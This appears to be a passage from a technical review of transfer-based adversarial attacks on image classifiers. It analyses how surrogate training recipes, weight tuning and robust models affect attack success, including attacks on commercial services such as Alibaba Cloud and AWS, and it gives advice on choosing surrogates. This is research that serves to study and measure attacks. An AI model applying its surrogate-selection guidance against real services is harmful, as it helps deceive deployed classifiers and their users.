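Ordinary training settings also act as regularizers. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied the target's learning rate, weight decay (which pulls all weights towards zero), momentum and batch size. The attacker used ten surrogates trained with default settings, so the results concern defence more than the choice of surrogate.

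Lower learning rates made targets harder to attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attack at 8/255 changed the predictions of a single ResNet18 on almost every CIFAR-10 image. The prediction stayed the same on 31% of images at 0.001 and 48% at 0.0001, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% to 89% and then 83%. Less weight decay and larger batches also helped in some settings. On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised resistance from 11% to 20% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47%.

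Zimmer and Karame report that targets trained at lower learning rates have higher curvature and less similar gradients. The drop in similarity is consistent with the drop in transfer. The cosine similarity between two networks' gradients is the same whichever one is the surrogate, so a surrogate trained at a very low rate should align poorly with targets trained at the default rate.

Their theorem does not show that roughness itself protects the target. They adapt the upper bound from Yang and colleagues and state that it falls as the target becomes less smooth, but higher curvature raises this bound, as the theory section explained. Only the accompanying loss of similarity can lower it.

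Another comparison challenges the distribution-shift hypothesis. An ensemble of seven networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set at a learning rate of 0.1 resisted the transfer attack on 0% of images. When each network was trained on a different seventh of the data, drawn from the same distribution, the ensemble resisted the attack on 63% of images, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 86% instead of 96%. Zimmer and Karame attribute the resistance partly to lower gradient similarity among the members, which they infer from the networks' diversity. If they are right, training networks on different or smaller samples can make their gradients less similar even when the distribution stays the same.

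### Tuning the surrogate's weights during the attack

An attacker can also adjust a surrogate that someone else trained. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* describes AWT, which adjusts the surrogate's weights at each step of the attack and then continues the attack on the adjusted surrogate. Each adjustment lowers the loss on both the original image and the current adversarial image, using a SAM-like step to keep the weights in a flat region. The attacker needs no training data, and the surrogate returns to its original weights afterwards.

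With a ResNet50 surrogate, AWT fooled the vision transformer ViT-B/16 in 59.0% of cases, compared with 49.2% for the flat-maximum attack by Ge and colleagues, which does not tune the surrogate's weights. With ResNet101, the gap was smaller, at 68.0% against 63.0%. AWT averages gradients in the same way as that attack, so the comparison roughly shows how much weight tuning adds.

To connect flat weights to smooth inputs, the paper shows that the lengths of the weight gradient and the input gradient have a 0.93 correlation across images. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both gradients contain the same factor $g$ in the first-layer calculation, and $g$ is large whenever the network fits an image poorly. Hard images will therefore have long gradients of both kinds, whether or not training for flat weights makes a network smoother. The paper's argument that the surrogate and target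 agree also depends on treating the target as a slightly perturbed copy of the surrogate, which is clearly wrong when the surrogate is a ResNet and the target is a transformer.

In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) combine weight tuning with a learned starting point for the attack. Their plot shows the surrogate's loss becoming flatter within about ten tuning steps. They also tested the two components separately on models that label every pixel of a street scene, measuring the average overlap between the predicted and correct regions. A lower score means a stronger attack.

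The learned starting point helped against convolutional targets, but adding weight tuning made the attack on them slightly weaker. With the convolutional surrogate FCN, tuning raised the score of one such target, DLV3-R101, from 4.64 to 5.30 (a higher score means a weaker attack). Against the transformer Setr, tuning strengthened the attack, lowering the score from 40.07 to 38.35. Tuning may remove some of what the surrogate shares with targets of the same architecture type while making the attack less specific to that type. In ImageNet classification, however, keeping weight tuning on throughout the attack raised average success against both convolutional targets (from 66.8% to 68.6%) and transformers (from 28.1% to 30.7%).

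Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to gradients that different architectures share, but they infer this sharing from transfer. The segmentation experiment would be a good place to measure the cosine similarity between gradients directly. If tuning lowers similarity to convolutional targets and raises it for transformers, shared gradients explain both changes in transfer. If similarity falls for both, the gain against transformers would have to come from smoothness.

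## Observational evidence: public models and commercial services

In most of the controlled experiments, the researchers trained both the surrogate and the target. Developers of real targets rarely disclose how they trained them. Tests on commercial services and public models therefore show whether training recipes still matter when the target was not built for the study. But these models usually differ in several ways at once, so a difference in transfer is hard to attribute to a single cause. A commercial service also returns only labels and confidence scores, so outsiders cannot measure how similar its gradients are to the surrogate's.

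The surrogate training recipes had large effects on transfer to one commercial service and no clear effect on transfer to another. Surveys of robust models found conflicting results on whether attacks transfer better from robust surrogates than from standard ones, but they used different perturbation budgets and strengths of adversarial training. Smoothness and gradient similarity can explain the conflicting results, although the theory did not predict them.

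### Attacks on commercial services

Zhang and colleagues attacked three commercial image-recognition services with images crafted on surrogates trained with different recipes. On Alibaba Cloud, the recipes made a large difference in untargeted attacks at 16/255:

| Surrogate's training | Success rate | Change from standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.2% | |
| CutMix | 29.2% | −23.0 |
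| Label smoothing | 33.6% | −18.6 |
| Mild adversarial training | 82.6% | +30.4 |
| Strong adversarial training | 60.0% | +7.8 |

CutMix and label smoothing reduce transfer success, as they did in the controlled experiments, and success rises and then falls as adversarial training gets stronger. This is good evidence that these patterns do not depend on the researchers' own target models.

The strongly trained surrogate still outperformed the standard one. This is consistent with the account, since smoothness should matter more at a budget as large as 16/255. But Alibaba's model might also resemble robust networks more than the standard targets in the laboratory did, which can't be checked without its gradients.

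On AWS, at a budget of 8/255, every recipe had a success rate between 7.8% and 11.4%. All the rates given here for the two services are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 test images per rate. With that many images, the standard error of the AWS rates would be about 1.3 percentage points, and chance could easily explain a spread of 3.6 points across several recipes. Most of the differences on Alibaba Cloud are far too large to be explained by chance.

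The AWS result is weak evidence for or against the account, because a better surrogate's advantage is hard to detect when almost every attack fails. Some of the apparent successes may also be images that the service would have mislabelled without an attack. Testing AWS with a larger budget, or Alibaba Cloud with a smaller one, would show how much of the contrast between the services is due to their different budgets.

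Testing a service also involves choices that do not arise with a laboratory classifier. The service has its own list of labels, so the tester must decide whether "dog" is a correct answer for a photograph of a beagle. It also receives an image file, so pixel values must be whole numbers, and compression may alter them further. In their benchmark of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues note that several studies test unrounded images, and they recommend saving images in a standard format before testing.

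### Why Mao and colleagues found no strong link

Mao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their own tests of commercial services. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, neither adversarial training nor data augmentation correlated strongly with transfer. Differences in the measure, the services or the sample of surrogates could explain the conflict.

The measure is a likely cause, because a correlation coefficient describes how well a straight line fits the data, but the effect of adversarial training rises and then falls as the training gets stronger. In the Alibaba Cloud results, mild training raises success by 30 points. Yet if standard, mild and strong training count as strengths 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between strength and success is only 0.25. Someone who saw only this correlation would conclude that adversarial training hardly matters.

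Combining results across services would weaken the link further. A recipe that changes success by 30 points on one service and by almost nothing on another has an average effect of about 15 points. The remaining variation would look chaotic to anyone who did not analyze the services separately.

The choice of surrogates may matter too. Zhang and colleagues compared training recipes within one architecture, whereas Mao and colleagues examined how several properties of surrogates interact. When architecture and other properties vary along with the recipe, the recipe accounts for a smaller share of the differences in transfer. The recipe could have a real effect and still be a poor guide for an attacker choosing among very different models.

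The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The Alibaba Cloud results contradict the general claim that these recipes do not matter on commercial services, but the AWS results support the weaker claim that an attacker cannot count on them. Reanalysing Mao and colleagues' data separately for each service, treating each training strength as its own category, would show how much disagreement remains.

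### A vision transformer trained with SAM

Adversarial images crafted on vision transformers often transfer poorly to other models. One explanation is that existing attacks do not fully exploit these surrogates, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training transformers may also contribute. They compared two public versions of ViT-B/16, one of them trained with SAM. The SAM version roughly doubled the attack success rate on some targets, although it was the less accurate classifier.

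This fits the earlier finding that SAM makes better surrogates and extends it to a very different architecture. It also fits the mixup and CutMix results, where better accuracy did not mean better transfer. But the two versions also differ in their pretraining and data augmentation. If the ordinary version was trained with mixup or similar methods, leaving them out of the SAM version's training could have improved transfer even without SAM. Under the account, that improvement would also come from gradient similarity, so the account can explain the result whichever difference was responsible.

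The choice of attack also seems to matter. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, nine attacks designed for transformers used a standard ViT as the surrogate, and their average success rates on the twelve other models and defences ranged from 42.9% to 73.6%. The best, LL2S, exploits redundancy inside the transformer, for example by reordering parts of its attention mechanism and leaving others out. To test whether SAM still helps when the attack is strong, one could train the same ViT with and without it, using the same data and augmentation, and attack both versions with LL2S.

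### Robust and standard surrogates in two surveys

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public benchmark of classifiers built to withstand adversarial images. For each dataset, they chose the least robust, median and most robust defended models as surrogates and compared them with undefended ones.

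In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used public weights for their standard models but trained the robust versions themselves. They tested transfer from four small surrogate architectures to eight larger target architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For each surrogate, they crafted 2,000 ImageNet images with MIG, an attack that adds momentum and averages gradients along a path from a black image to the current one.

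The table shows the targets' average loss of accuracy in percentage points. For Awad and colleagues' study, each loss is the targets' average accuracy on unaltered images (78.3% for standard targets and 64.3% for robust ones) minus their accuracy under attack. Where two numbers appear, they are the lowest and highest averages for the three defended surrogates.

| Study, dataset and attack budget | Standard target, standard surrogate | Standard target, robust surrogate | Robust target, standard surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
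|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4 | 14.7–22.2 | 2.5 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 33.2 | 5.4–8.2 | 1.7 | 3.4–4.4 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 16.2 | 51.2 |

Both studies found that robust surrogates are better than standard ones for attacking robust targets. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for matched surrogates and extends them to many architectures and defences. Against standard targets, however, robust surrogates did much worse than standard ones in Fenaux and colleagues' tests but slightly better in Awad and colleagues'.

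Awad and colleagues also report that robust surrogates are most effective against other robust models, because attacks from them lower accuracy to 13.2% on robust targets and 26.6% on standard ones. Much of this gap existed before the attack, since robust targets are less accurate on unaltered images. The attack lowers accuracy by about 51 percentage points on both kinds of target.

### Can the account explain both surveys?

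The two surveys used different attack budgets, 4/255 and 16/255. Robust surrogates did relatively better at 16/255, as we would expect if smoothness matters more as the budget grows.

The strength of adversarial training also differed. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of 2/255, half the budget at which RobustBench tests its ImageNet models. RobustBench uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and developers generally train for the benchmark's budget. A perturbation of 8/255 can have a greater Euclidean length than any that Zhang and colleagues used for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Most public robust models were therefore probably trained at well above the strength at which surrogates work best against standard targets.

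Some of Awad and colleagues' results support the idea that gradient similarity is involved. Standard surrogates beat their robust versions in only 5 of the 32 pairings with standard targets. Three of those five pair a small model with a larger one of the same design: DenseNet121 with DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base. In the other two, the standard surrogate wins by at most 1.4 points. Closely related standard networks probably start with unusually similar gradients, so adversarial training can remove more of that similarity. The same may be true of DenseNet121 in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

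Like Springer and colleagues, Awad and colleagues prefer an explanation based on shared features. They show that a robust DenseNet121 responds to the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the standard version responds more to feather texture and background. They argue that many networks depend on such object parts. Their evidence is a set of example images, and they did not measure gradient similarity or smoothness. The explanation also fits poorly with Fenaux and colleagues' survey, in which robust surrogates did poorly against standard targets. The two would be compatible if Springer and colleagues are right that very robust models stop using features that standard models need.

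An experiment by Fenaux and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. One of their nine attacks, LGV, fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV made undefended targets misclassify 95.5% of images, while no other attack exceeded 32.8%. Against defended targets, LGV raised the error rate by only 3.8 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for the best attack. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning undoes the surrogate's defence.

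The distribution-shift hypothesis would predict this recovery if the extra training used ordinary images, because the surrogate's gradients should then become more like those of standard networks. The architecture stays the same, so it cannot explain the change. But a surrogate that has lost its defence is also easier to fool, so the recovery could come from more effective attacks as well as from better gradient alignment. Fenaux and colleagues did not measure gradients before and after the extra training, so their results cannot separate the two.

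### No consistent correlation among robust models

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether more robust surrogates transfer better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that a surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor in transfer.

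Ten surrogates are too few to support a strong conclusion, since even an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. The models also come from many research projects, so their architectures, training data and defence methods vary along with their robustness.

A weak correlation in this test is consistent with the smoothness and gradient similarity account. Smoothness levels off as adversarial training gets stronger, so strongly defended models may all be about equally smooth. Their similarity to other defended models could depend more on architecture and data than on small differences in robustness. The targets were also all defended, so the test did not measure the rise and fall in transfer to standard targets.

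A positive correlation would also have been consistent with the account, because more robust surrogates could have gradients more like those of other robust models. The test would be more informative if it included smoothness and gradient similarity, which researchers can compute for public models because their weights are available. The account predicts that these two measurements would explain differences in transfer that robustness does not.

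### When the attack fails on the surrogate

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested public robust and standard classifiers at large and small budgets. They used only images that every model classified correctly, so ordinary errors could not count as successful attacks.

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD on a standard ResNet50 surrogate fooled a standard ViT-B in 3.0% of cases and a standard ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, in 8.8%. With a robust Swin-B, a vision transformer, as the surrogate, these rates were 71.4% and 68.0%. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, and the study includes no matching PGD result for a standard Swin-B. Still, the results are consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that a robust surrogate can be very effective against standard targets at this budget.

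Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a budget of 16/255 can exaggerate transfer, because changes that large may damage the image enough to confuse any classifier. The standard surrogate had the same budget here and mostly failed, so the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. But robust surrogates might produce changes that damage the visible object more. This objection applies less to targeted attacks, because general damage rarely produces one particular wrong answer. In Springer and colleagues' targeted attacks at the same budget, slightly robust surrogates also did much better than standard ones.

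At 4/255, the robust surrogates lose most of their effectiveness. PGD on a robust ResNet50 fooled a standard ResNet50 in only 5.6% of cases. The study also reports how often the attack fooled the surrogate itself:

| Robust surrogate | PGD success on the surrogate itself at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 32.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% |

At this budget, attacks on robust surrogates thus fail to fool the surrogates themselves on most images. Fenaux and colleagues used the same budget on ImageNet and also took their robust surrogates from RobustBench, so this problem probably affected their results too. Zhang and colleagues' claim covers only effective attacks, so much of the apparent conflict between the surveys may fall outside it. That makes the conflict weaker evidence both for and against the account.

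Failure on the surrogate explains only part of the low transfer rate. Even if every image that fooled the standard ResNet50 had also fooled the robust one, only about 17% of the successful attacks would have transferred. Low gradient similarity between the two models could plausibly explain the rest.

### Transfer in opposite directions

Gradient similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, adversarial examples made on the robust ResNet50 fooled the standard one in 5.6% of cases, while those made on the standard ResNet50 fooled the robust one in 0.4%.

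Part of this asymmetry arises because the robust target is harder to fool. Wang, Zheng and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. The adjusted figures are 5.6% and 1.2%. The adjustment is rough, and the second figure rests on just two of 500 images. Still, the remaining difference is in the direction the account predicts, since the robust surrogate should be smoother.

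Wang, Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation. They divide pixel values into those to which a model is sensitive and those that have little effect on it. A standard network is sensitive to many scattered pixels, so an attack on it uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that have little effect on a robust target. A robust network is sensitive to fewer pixels, mostly on the object, and changing those pixels can affect standard networks as well. They recommend surrogates that are sensitive to few pixels.

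The models were compared by replacing each entry of the input gradient with +1, −1 or 0, depending on its sign and whether its magnitude exceeded a fixed threshold, and then computing the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. Robust classifiers had clearly positive similarity to one another, even across architectures. Similarity was near zero between two standard models and between a standard model and a robust one.

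These results fit the account fairly well. If mixed pairs are about as dissimilar as pairs of standard models, the smoother surrogate should transfer better at a large budget, and the robust Swin-B did. But the maps are a crude substitute for gradient similarity. Because the threshold is fixed, a change in a network's confidence can alter the map even when the gradient's direction stays the same. A better test would measure the cosine similarity between the gradients and how much the gradient's direction changes during the attack.

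### Choosing a surrogate from public models

An attacker who knows whether the target is defended should usually choose a surrogate of the same kind. Fenaux and colleagues found that using only undefended surrogates understates the threat to defended CIFAR-10 models. The best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the defended models' error rate by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for the best attack from a defended surrogate.

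An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended should choose a surrogate based on what the defender is likely to do. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game where each side picks a defended or an undefended model. For one attack on ImageNet, the attacker does best by using a defended surrogate about 95% of the time, because a sensible defender will usually defend. Knowing the defender's choice beforehand would raise the error rate by only 0.34 points. These figures are for attacks at 4/255. At 16/255, Awad and colleagues' results favour a mildly robust surrogate against both kinds of target, so the attacker would have less reason to guess which kind it faces.

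Fine-tuning a public model can improve transfer more than choosing a different one. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA had an average success rate of 85.8% on the twelve models and defences other than its ResNet50 surrogate, compared with 33.1% for the momentum-based attack. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point in the direction in which images become more or less typical of a class. This direction depends on the data and not on any particular network, which may be why the method works on so many targets. The result suggests a way to improve gradient similarity without knowing the target, though the benchmark reports only success rates and does not measure that similarity.

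A strong attack can make up for an ordinary surrogate. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image, reached 90.4% on the same twelve without retraining the ResNet50. It needs more computation for each image, whereas a surrogate needs to be fine-tuned only once.

Most of the benchmark's attacks use ResNet50 as the surrogate, but ResNet50 models can be trained in different ways. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used software library, has released new ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and they recommend these for evaluation. The new models make sense as targets because they are more robust, but they could be worse surrogates if the augmentation includes mixup or CutMix. Two studies that use "ResNet50" could then report very different success rates for the same attack. Crafting adversarial images on both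 the old and the new weights would test this directly, without training any models.
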